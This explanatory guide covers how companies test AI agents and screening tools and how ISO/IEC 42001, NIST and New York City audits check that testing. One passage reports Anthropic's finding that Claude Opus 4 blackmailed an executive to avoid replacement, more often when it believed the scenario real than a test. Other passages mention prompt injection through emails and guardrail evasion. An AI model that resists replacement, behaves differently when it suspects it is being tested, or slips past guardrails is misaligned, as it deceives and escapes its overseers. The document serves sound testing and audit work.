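Many testers use a language model to grade outputs, but it can miss failures, and asking it several times does little to correct its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If a grader catches only 80% of wrong refunds, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the company needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. The company can test the grader on conversations with known mistakes. If the grader catches all of 59 wrong refunds, the company can be 95% confident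 that it misses fewer than 5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a similar calculation to limit a grader's error rate. For payments, the company can avoid relying on the grader by comparing the amount paid with the order record.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons to monitor systems in use. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional firm where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison relies on the model's own statements, so something other than detecting a test may explain part of the gap. Still, the company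 should make its test orders look like real ones and compare the test results with checks of live conversations.

### When to test again

A company should decide in advance which changes require new tests, because a team in a hurry can always argue that a change is too small to matter. The table gives possible rules for the refund agent.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the language model | All the tests |
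| Prompt | The company rewrites the agent's instructions on discounts | The automated conversations and a short attack |
| Tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | The fraud tests, including attacks that combine tools |
| Data source | The agent starts to read customers' emails | The automated conversations, and attacks with instructions hidden in emails |
| User group | The shop opens in Germany | A new sample of conversations, in German |
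| No known change | Six months have passed | An attack with the latest techniques and a sample of recent conversations |

The last row is necessary because customers and attackers change even when the agent does not.

NIST calls for testing before deployment and "regularly while in operation". Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor how a system and its components behave in production, and under Measure 1.2 they regularly check whether their metrics are still suitable. Organisations set their own schedule for reviewing the risk management process under Govern 1.5.

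NIST's crosswalk maps Measure 2.4 to three parts of ISO/IEC 42001: clause 9.1 on monitoring, the control on operation, and the control on event logs. The operation control requires the company to define and document what the system needs while in use, and the recommended minimum includes performance monitoring. The event log control requires the company to decide when to record events, with logging at least while the system is in use. Significant changes also trigger a new risk assessment under clause 8.2, but the company decides whether the assessment calls for new tests. A list of triggers like the one above fills that gap by specifying when to test again.

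How often to monitor is an open question at NIST. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 publications, list it as unsettled, along with whether monitoring should depend on a system's risk. They also describe practical obstacles, such as suppliers' rapid releases, the cost of human reviewers, and correct answers that become known late or never, as with applicants whom the screening tool rejects.

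### NIST's proof and its limits

NIST has a mathematical argument for continuing to test security after release. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests. Its main conclusion is that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (NIST, 2026).

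The proof works by contradiction. For any length n, some harmful prompts can be produced only by computer programs longer than n, because there are infinitely many harmful prompts and only finitely many programs of length n or less. If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, someone could write a program that searches all harmful prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. For a large n, that program would be much shorter than n, because it needs only the number n and a fixed set of instructions. It would therefore have produced a prompt that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot prove every truth about harmful prompts.

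Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. This conclusion goes further than the contradiction itself, because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the programs that could produce it. A system that refused every request would be useless, but it would never let a harmful one through. The practical case for repeated testing does not depend on Vassilev's conclusion, because real systems accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one, and attackers keep finding new ones that work.

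The proof also gives no failure rate and no method of finding the harmful prompts, so the company can't use it to tell whether its agent fails once in a hundred attacks or once in a billion, or to decide whether to retest every week or every year.

Firm limits on what an agent can do are still possible. According to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), no method can decide for every possible program whether it stays within its refund limit. But the company needs to check only one program, and it can choose a simple one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar point about software that approves an agent's plans. The software needs only a checkable set of plans that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must forbid, rather than a correct classification of every plan. For refunds, a small program that pays only for a real, recent order of up to $100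 can meet this requirement.

NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

### The refund agent after a supplier update

The company sets a limit of 1% for wrong refunds. It originally estimated that the agent would overpay in one conversation out of 100, and an agent with that rate would fail the test about 95% of the time. The company therefore first corrects the most common mistake, which involves discounts, and now expects about one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations. It chooses the test with 473 conversations and one allowed failure, and bases each conversation on a different past order so that the results depend less on each other.

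The costs below are invented.

| Check after an update | Cost |
|---|---|
| 473 automated conversations at 20 cents each | $95 |
| A colleague plays the fraudster for two days (16 hours at $60) | $960 |
| A colleague slips 59 bad refunds into the approval queue (two hours) | $120 |
| Total | $1,175 |

If the supplier updates the model every month, the company pays about $14,100 a year. Most of this is for people's time, so running fewer automated conversations would save very little. The company could save more by keeping each model version for three months, which would cost $4,700 a year. However, it would wait longer for security fixes, and the supplier may not keep old versions available.

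A short first test can also prevent wasted work. If an update has raised the failure rate to 5%, a $12 run of 59 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The company can then reject the update before a colleague spends two days attacking it.

These tests can show whether the new version is within the limit, but not whether it is slightly worse than the old one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each version.

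Testing for fraud with random conversations is also too expensive. The company estimated one successful fraud in 100,000 conversations, and ruling out that rate would take 299,572 conversations with no successful fraud. At 20 cents each, they would cost about $60,000 per update, while the expected loss from fraud is $18,000 a year. The money is better spent on attack campaigns and on the small program that enforces the refund rules.

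Some suppliers change a model without warning. ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor, suggests handling this with supplier checks, contract terms and a fallback provider, under ISO/IEC 42001's third-party controls. The company could ask for notice of updates in its contract and run the 59 conversations every week, for about $600 a year.

Monitoring can catch some of what these tests miss. Software can compare every payment with the order record, but a wrongly refused claim leaves no payment to check, so an employee reads 20 random conversations a day. If an unannounced update makes the agent wrongly refuse claims in 2% of its 250 daily conversations, the employee has a 33% chance of reading at least one of those conversations on the first day and a 94% chance within a week. By the end of that week, the agent would have turned away about 35 customers with valid claims.

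## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit examines

In an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit, outside auditors check whether an organisation has assessed its AI risks, chosen controls to match them and followed its own rules. They rely mainly on records, interviews and observation, and have no clear duty to test the AI themselves. The audit's length depends first on how many people work with AI and in what roles. How dangerous the systems are can also affect the length, but less predictably.

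### Who checks the auditors

ISO writes standards but does not inspect companies or award certificates, as the think tank CEPA points out. Private certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check whether they are competent and impartial.

Certification bodies have to meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for applicants to India's accreditation board, reproduces much of both. CEN's public enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42006 in Europe ran until 10 October (*prEN ISO/IEC 42006*, 2026).

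Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, describes how it checks certification bodies in its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026). It spends a day reviewing the certification body's documents and two to four days at the body's office, depending on which accreditations the body already has. It also watches the body carry out an audit. After that, it visits the office at least once a year and watches one audit per accreditation cycle. A buyer can therefore infer from accreditation that someone has watched the certification body at work, though probably with a different client.

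There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey, summarised in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards but not this one. It counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. NovelVista, a training company, cites estimates from industry compilations that about 350 organisations had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by mid-2026.

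There is no reliable count of accredited certification bodies either, although the number is growing. DQS (2026) announced in February that ANAB, the US accreditation body, had accredited it. In March, BSI (2026) added ANAB's accreditation to those it already had from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

### The three-year cycle

| Audit | When | What the auditors look at |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before certification | The design of the management system, and whether the client is ready for stage 2 |
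| Stage 2 | Before certification | Whether the system works in practice |
| Surveillance | In the first and second years | Selected areas, changes, complaints and earlier findings |
| Recertification | In the third year, before the certificate expires | The whole system again |

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Some certification bodies visit more often; LRQA's surveillance visits are normally six months apart, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. LRQA's stage 1 audit usually takes two days. At stage 2, LRQA confirms that the client has completed at least one internal audit and one management review.

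Auditors record a failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. LRQA calls it major if it raises significant doubt that the management system can achieve its aims, and minor if it is a weakness that has not yet done much damage. If the company of 40 has a rule to test its screening tool every three months, one missing test record would probably be a minor nonconformity. Failing to test the tool at all since its release would probably be a major one.

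Before a company can be certified, it must correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction. If this takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the certification body must repeat stage 2. A minor nonconformity requires only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a newly certified company can still have gaps in its testing.

Someone who did not carry out the audit makes the certification decision. Once certified, the company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as new owners or a wider scope. The listed examples do not include a new version of the refund agent, so the agent could change several times between visits without the certification body being told.

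### What the auditors have to establish

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit aims to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has based its controls on its risk assessment, and whether the client has achieved its own objectives. At stage 2, the auditors also confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures.

For the screening tool, an auditor could start with the impact assessment, which records that good applicants over 50 may lose a chance at a job. The auditor then reads the risk assessment, which rates the tool as high-risk, and looks for a control that addresses this risk. The control is a rule that someone outside the project must test the tool on 2,000 applications. Finally, the auditor asks for the latest test record and interviews the tester. The auditor would report a finding if a high risk had no control or if a test due in September never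 happened.

The auditor has much less power over how strict the company's rules are. An auditor can ask who approved the 5% limit on wrongly rejected applicants and whether they considered the harm to those people. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, and no requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 sets a number for this limit.

A company with modest rules can therefore have an easier audit than one with ambitious rules. Suppose the company of 40 promises to test its tool on 2,000 applications every quarter and misses one quarter, while a competitor promises to test a similar tool on 200 applications once a year and does so. The company of 40 has broken its own rule, even though it tested 30 times as many applications that year. The competitor's auditors could still object if its risk assessment ignored applicants, because they must make sure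 that the assessment adequately reflects what the client does.

### How auditors choose their evidence

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists interviews, observation, and the review of documents and records as ways to gather evidence. Auditors use "appropriate sampling" rather than checking everything. Suppose the company updated its tools 20 times in a year and skipped the required tests for two of those updates. An auditor who picks five updates at random has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two. Picking ten raises the chance to 76%. LRQA warns clients that finding no problems in an area does not prove that there are none. Audit reports must include a statement that the auditors worked from a sample.

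Under ISO/IEC 42006, the stage 1 review should allow a "risk-based selection of audit evidence for stage 2", so auditors do not have to sample at random. They can examine every test of the screening tool and only one of the summariser. This is one of the clearest ways an audit can scale with risk, but it depends on the auditor's judgement and on the client having rated its systems sensibly.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client intends to withhold relevant information, such as source code or raw data. If the body cannot audit the management system adequately without that information, it must postpone the audit until the client grants access. An auditor may then inspect the screening tool's training data, for example, to check whether they include enough older applicants.

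### Whether auditors have to test the AI

ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows an auditor to run tests on an AI system but does not require it, since its list of audit methods is open-ended and does not include testing. The ISO/IEC 42006 clauses in NABCB's checklist do not require such tests either, but the checklist does not reproduce that standard's clause on conducting audits.

LRQA comes closest to describing a duty to test. Its list for stage 2 includes requirements for "functional testing through representative sampling" of controls that affect the quality of a product, service or process, and it relates this testing to the number of AI products on the market or the number of users. The wording refers to controls and does not clearly include the AI itself. For example, an auditor could test the refund agent's safeguards by putting a bad refund in the approval queue, without sending the agent any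 messages.

A buyer should therefore assume that the auditors only read the supplier's test records, unless the supplier can show that they did more. Auditors can cheaply do more by watching the company run its own tests, since observation counts as evidence. The company's 473 automated refund conversations cost $95 to run, and an auditor who watched them would know that the test exists, that it works and that the results match the records.

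Judging whether a test is any good takes more expertise. According to the AIQI Consortium, technical experts may support auditors in assessing evaluation criteria. An expert could notice that all 473 conversations are in English although a tenth of the customers write in Spanish. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the expert must work alongside an auditor and cannot act as one.

### How long the audit takes

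Certification bodies calculate audit time from a table in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006. The audit firm Sensiba reproduces part of it, including the rows below. The figures are in auditor days, so two auditors working for three days count as six days.

| People working with AI | AI user | AI developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
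| 46–65 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

The example company has 40 people working on AI. If it had bought all three tools and only used them, the table would give six audit days. Because it also builds its tools, it has several roles and needs 11.5 days. Its headcount could be higher than it expects, since Sensiba recommends including contractors and the IT and security staff who support the AI, with part-time work counted as full-time equivalents. Six more people would raise the headcount to 46 and lengthen the audit to 13 days.

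BSI charges €2,390 a day for a related service, assessing quality management under the EU AI Act. At that rate, 11.5 days would cost about €27,500.

That time has to cover clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, the applicable Annex A controls, all three tools and report writing. If stage 1 takes two days, 9.5 days remain. Repeating the company's main test of its screening tool would take longer than that. If a recruiter needs three minutes to judge each application, 2,000 applications take 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour days.

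The table has no column for risk, so a company whose 40 people built and used three meeting summarisers would start from the same 11.5 days. But certification bodies can adjust this figure, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to consider the risks of the client's products, processes and activities, along with seven other factors such as complexity and the results of earlier audits. Annex A of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has sections on adjustment factors and deviations from the baseline, but their headings do not show how many days, if any, a high-risk system adds.

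Certification bodies have ways to take risk into account. BSI counts the high-risk and sensitive systems when it sets the length of its assessments under the EU AI Act. Accredia expects certification bodies to take a risk-based approach when they choose between two options in Annex B for calculating audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to adapt their surveillance programme to the risks and effects of the client's AI systems, and to justify that programme.

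Even so, a limit on reductions in audit time can cancel out an adjustment for risk. In September 2024, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered a question about audits of IT service management. One certification body's tool gave the maximum reduction of 30% in 95% of cases. In one example, the reductions added up to 70%, partly because the client already had another certificate. The client's complex business processes added back 10%, leaving a reduction of 60%, which the tool capped at 30%. The audit time would have been the same if the processes had been simple. If the time for an AI audit were calculated this way, a dangerous system could get no extra time.

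The company can ask the certification body for its calculation of the audit's duration, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to record the duration and the reasons for it. It helps to ask how many days the audit would take without the screening tool.

### Who may carry out the audit

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs an education equivalent to a university degree, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. An auditor also needs at least 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

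A lead auditor should have worked on at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had done so when the standard came out, three information security audits can count instead during a transition period that runs into 2027. A lead auditor may therefore still be fairly new to AI. Accredia tells certification bodies to check that an auditor's experience covers current technologies and risks.

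Certification bodies are not allowed to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also cannot do a client's internal audits, even if the audits are called something else. These rules keep them from judging their own work. An auditor may tell a company that its fairness test could be improved but may not recommend a specific replacement, so a company that wants such advice has to hire a different firm.

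### What a buyer should read and ask for

The scope is the most important part of a certificate because a single department can be certified, so a supplier's certificate may not cover the product on offer. The certification AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named services, so customers could not rely on it for other AWS services.

The certification body has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It also checks that the client's risk assessment covers connections with outside services and departments. If the company certified only its customer service department, its risk assessment would have to cover how the refund agent uses a payment system that another department runs.

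The certificate of the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of products, in consulting and in internal processes. A buyer interested in an AI feature in one of those products should ask whether the certificate covers the feature itself. The certificate also gives the version and date of the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company applies. The last on-site audit was on 2 April 2026, the decision followed a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

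The same certificate carries a notice, required by ISO/IEC 42006, that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". A supplier may say that it has a certified management system, but may not use the certificate to suggest that its refund agent is certified. Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

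Two further checks take a few minutes. The buyer can look for an accreditation mark and ask the certification body to confirm the certificate's status and scope, which it must do on request. The buyer can also check whether the first audit took place before July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was published with the final rules on AI auditors and audit time. The first audit at AWS took place before then.

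For anything beyond this, the buyer has to ask the supplier, because the certification body may not disclose confidential information without the client's consent. These questions would be the most useful for a retailer buying the refund agent:

- Which AI systems did the auditors sample, and did they look at this one?
- What nonconformities did they find, and which are still open?
- What does the Statement of Applicability leave out?
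- What are the test plan and the limits for this agent, and when did the supplier set them?
- How many tests did the current version go through, and how many did it fail?

The retailer should also ask how long the supplier has been running these tests. According to the AIQI Consortium, a new organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures. Its certificate would then be little evidence of how well it follows them with real customers.

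A buyer can also decide which suppliers need a certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* mentions that Microsoft's supplier programme requires one for some high-risk uses of AI. The retailer could likewise ask the supplier of its refund agent for a certificate and test results, but ask for neither from the supplier of a meeting summariser.

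## Whether outsiders can check the testing

An outsider can check an organisation's testing if the organisation has made claims that could turn out to be false, kept the evidence, and given someone independent access to it. Organisations that say they follow the NIST framework, or that they test in proportion to risk, often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A legal duty to hire an auditor does not guarantee that all three are met either, as New York City's law on recruitment software shows.

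### Criteria, evidence and access

Auditability is how far someone independent can establish whether a claim is true. It depends on three conditions.

The criteria have to be precise enough that a test could show the tool doesn't meet them. An example is "The tool rejects at most 5% of suitable applicants in any age group", which the first version of the example company's screening tool failed to meet. A claim like "We test our screening tool thoroughly" is too vague, because no test result would contradict it.

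A company has to keep the evidence until someone checks it. For the screening tool, the evidence includes the applications, the recruiters' judgements, the tool's decisions, the version number and the failed first test. If the company overwrote the failed result with the later pass, nobody could see that the tool once rejected 7% of suitable older applicants.

To check the testing, someone with no stake in the result needs access to the evidence and should ideally be able to rerun part of the test. A buyer who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

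The table applies these conditions to two common claims.

| | "Our AI governance is aligned with NIST" | "We test riskier systems harder" |
|---|---|---|
| Could the claim fail? | Hardly, because NIST lets an organisation select outcomes and set its own tolerance | Only if written rules cover both the choice of tier and the tests for each tier |
| Does the evidence survive? | Perhaps. NIST suggests records but can't require them | Only if the company keeps test records for every tier, including failures |
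| Who has access? | Nobody by right, because no NIST certificate exists and so no certification auditor visits | An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, if the rules belong to a certified management system. A buyer needs a contract |

A company can make its NIST claim checkable by narrowing it. For example, it could say that it applies Measure 2.11 to its screening tool, with a 5% limit for each age group, then offer the test record and hire an auditor to check that statement.

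An auditor needs test records from more than one risk tier to check a claim that testing scales with risk. A retailer that sees only the refund agent's test results can tell how thoroughly the supplier tested that agent, but not whether the supplier tests its other systems differently. The auditor also has to look for systems in the wrong tier, such as a summariser that managers now use in performance reviews, because their test records can look complete by the standards of a low tier.

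### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the audit can support | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some safety filters switched off, and a few internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in this system | Whether staff follow the documents, and whether the company is hiding anything |
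| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | A partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company tested as it said and followed its release rules | Areas outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware |
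| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

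Like any assurance level, an AAL rates the audit rather than the system. A high-assurance audit could give high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Someone still has to decide which risks need which level. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels suit cases where a wrong conclusion would do more harm or where the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Beyond their two recommendations, they leave the choice open.

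The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An accurate audit of one system can still mislead, because the company may have a riskier system that the auditor never saw. If the company of 40 showed an auditor only its refund agent, the auditor could not discover that its screening tool was rejecting older applicants.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version and settings it relies on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level if either changes significantly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not tied to a model version in this way.

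### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that these audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. Even AAL-1 would cost about ten times as much as the example company's certification audit. They say that automation and reusable infrastructure could lower the price, and that companies can reserve the higher levels for the most serious risks. But they concede that the savings may disappear if rising risks justify spending more computing power on audits.

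Developers also worry that an auditor with deep access could leak a model, trade secrets or details that help attackers. The proposed solution borrows methods from company takeovers, where a small team examines confidential files in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Special software could also let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so it remains unproven for the largest models.

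Brundage and colleagues think specialist organisations probably have only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They suggest accrediting auditors, training academics and combining large professional firms with small specialist ones. They expect these measures to be enough for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not if every developer asked for the highest level immediately. They warn that demanding more audits than the market can supply would encourage auditors to be less thorough.

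Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could benefit if more companies had to buy audits.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. They must publish a summary and notify candidates that they use the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit, although an employer may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

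For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers that use the same software differently can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

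An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance." The company of 40 could argue that its screening tool falls outside the law because a recruiter reviews every rejection. An applicant could not check how much weight the recruiter gives the tool's output.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. By the study's calculation, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year. A published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more.

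Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected 44 reports from July 2023 to November 2024, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

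In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.9, but another 60 applicants did not state their race. If all 60 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45/160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.31.

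Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could be below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. That case is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

*Null Compliance* found that nearly all published audits reported ratios above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one lower ratio in 53% of audits. The difference may arise partly because each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread across many audits. The later collection was also larger. Neither sample includes audits that employers did not publish, which may have had worse results.

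Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, overwriting it. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved it properly. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether a change in the results reflected a change in the tool. They recommend a central public archive that keeps old audits available.

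Even a perfect audit under this law could have missed the fault in the example company's screening tool, because the law does not require a comparison by age.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the responsible city agency. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency.

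The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

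### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. A fee that does not depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still hope for more work from the company. Testers of frontier models also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing the terms of the contract, limiting how much an auditor earns from one client, and making people wait before they move between auditors and the companies they audit. Other industries often set the income limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which could be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few clients. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

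Independent testers can check little without enough access to the model. Most outside testers of frontier models have had the same access as ordinary users, often for only days or weeks. Some developers have updated a model during a test, and some have substituted a weaker version without notice when their computers were overloaded, so the tester may have examined a different model from the one customers use.

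A current dispute over security audits shows what can happen if the evidence is false. The start-up Delve sells software for passing audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve promised to get companies through the process in days rather than weeks or months, and claimed to have more than 1,000 customers.

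In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and of sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, writing as deepdelver, alleges that the evidence included board meetings and tests that never happened, and that Delve in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the number of allegedly near-identical reports at 493. These allegations concern information security rather than ISO/IEC 42001.

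Still, a buyer of AI faces the same danger, because a fabricated test record can look like a real one. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable themselves. A retailer could ask the supplier of its refund agent to rerun ten recorded tests on a video call, and could contact the auditor directly to confirm the report. Identical reports are a warning sign but don't prove fraud. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in different employers' audits, which pooled data might explain.

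### Building on another firm's model

All three of the example company's tools use a language model from a supplier, so the company has only part of the evidence about them. The OCC's examiner framework includes supplier risk in assurance. The table shows how the company and its supplier could divide the evidence.

| Question | What the supplier may provide | What the company can test | What neither can show |
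|---|---|---|---|
| Is this still the model that the company tested? | A version number and notice of updates | Whether the answers to a fixed set of prompts change | That no brief change between two checks affected customers |
| Can a fraudster manipulate it? | Results of attacks on the model | Attacks on the complete refund agent, including its payment tools | That no untried attack would work |
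| Does it treat older applicants fairly? | General bias tests and a description of the training data | The screening tool's decisions on applications that recruiters have judged | That it will treat future applicants the same way |
| Does it behave differently when it detects a test? | Studies of the model's inner workings, if the supplier has done any | Differences between test results and live conversations | That no hidden behaviour remains |

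The supplier can't vouch for the refund agent because it does not know the company's payment system or refund rules, and the company can't inspect the model's training. Combining their evidence does not fully solve the problem, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when an agent links several actions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. That is too strict for some claims. If a small conventional program blocks every refund over $100, an auditor can verify the limit without knowing anything about the model. The argument is stronger for the screening tool, because the model makes the judgement. The AALs would not help the company directly, since they apply only to developers of frontier models.

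A supplier's assurances are of little use if nobody can test them. In 2025, New York State auditors examined an AI system that monitors prisoners' phone calls. The vendor said it had reduced bias, but the auditors could not verify whether its measures worked, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The prison department also had no formal plan to measure the system's error rate. It could have started by having people transcribe a sample of calls and comparing the results across groups of speakers.

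When a supplier mentions outside testing, the company should ask who did it, which version they tested, what access they had, how long they spent, and whether the supplier could stop them from publishing. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, covers several of these points. The company should also get permission to show the answers to its own auditor, who can't use confidential evidence to check the company's claims without seeing it.

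### Box-ticking or better practice

Critics fear that AI audits reward paperwork, and the best evidence for this comes from New York City. One auditor there declared that tools "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. However, the city's law requires statistics about a tool's results, not an examination of how the employer manages it. The New York audits are therefore stronger evidence against vague criteria and poor data than against audits of a company's processes, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001. Outsiders know much less about the quality of those process audits because the reports are usually confidential.

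Supporters argue that companies prepare better when they expect an outsider to check their work. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is good evidence for independent testing with deep access, but the institutes tested the models directly, which a process audit need not do.

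The Comptroller's review is a closer example of a process audit that worked. State auditors examined how the city agency handled complaints and checked reports, found serious weaknesses and obtained promises of change. Unlike many private auditors, they could redo the agency's checks and did not depend on it for future business. It is too early to say whether the promised changes have left job applicants better off.

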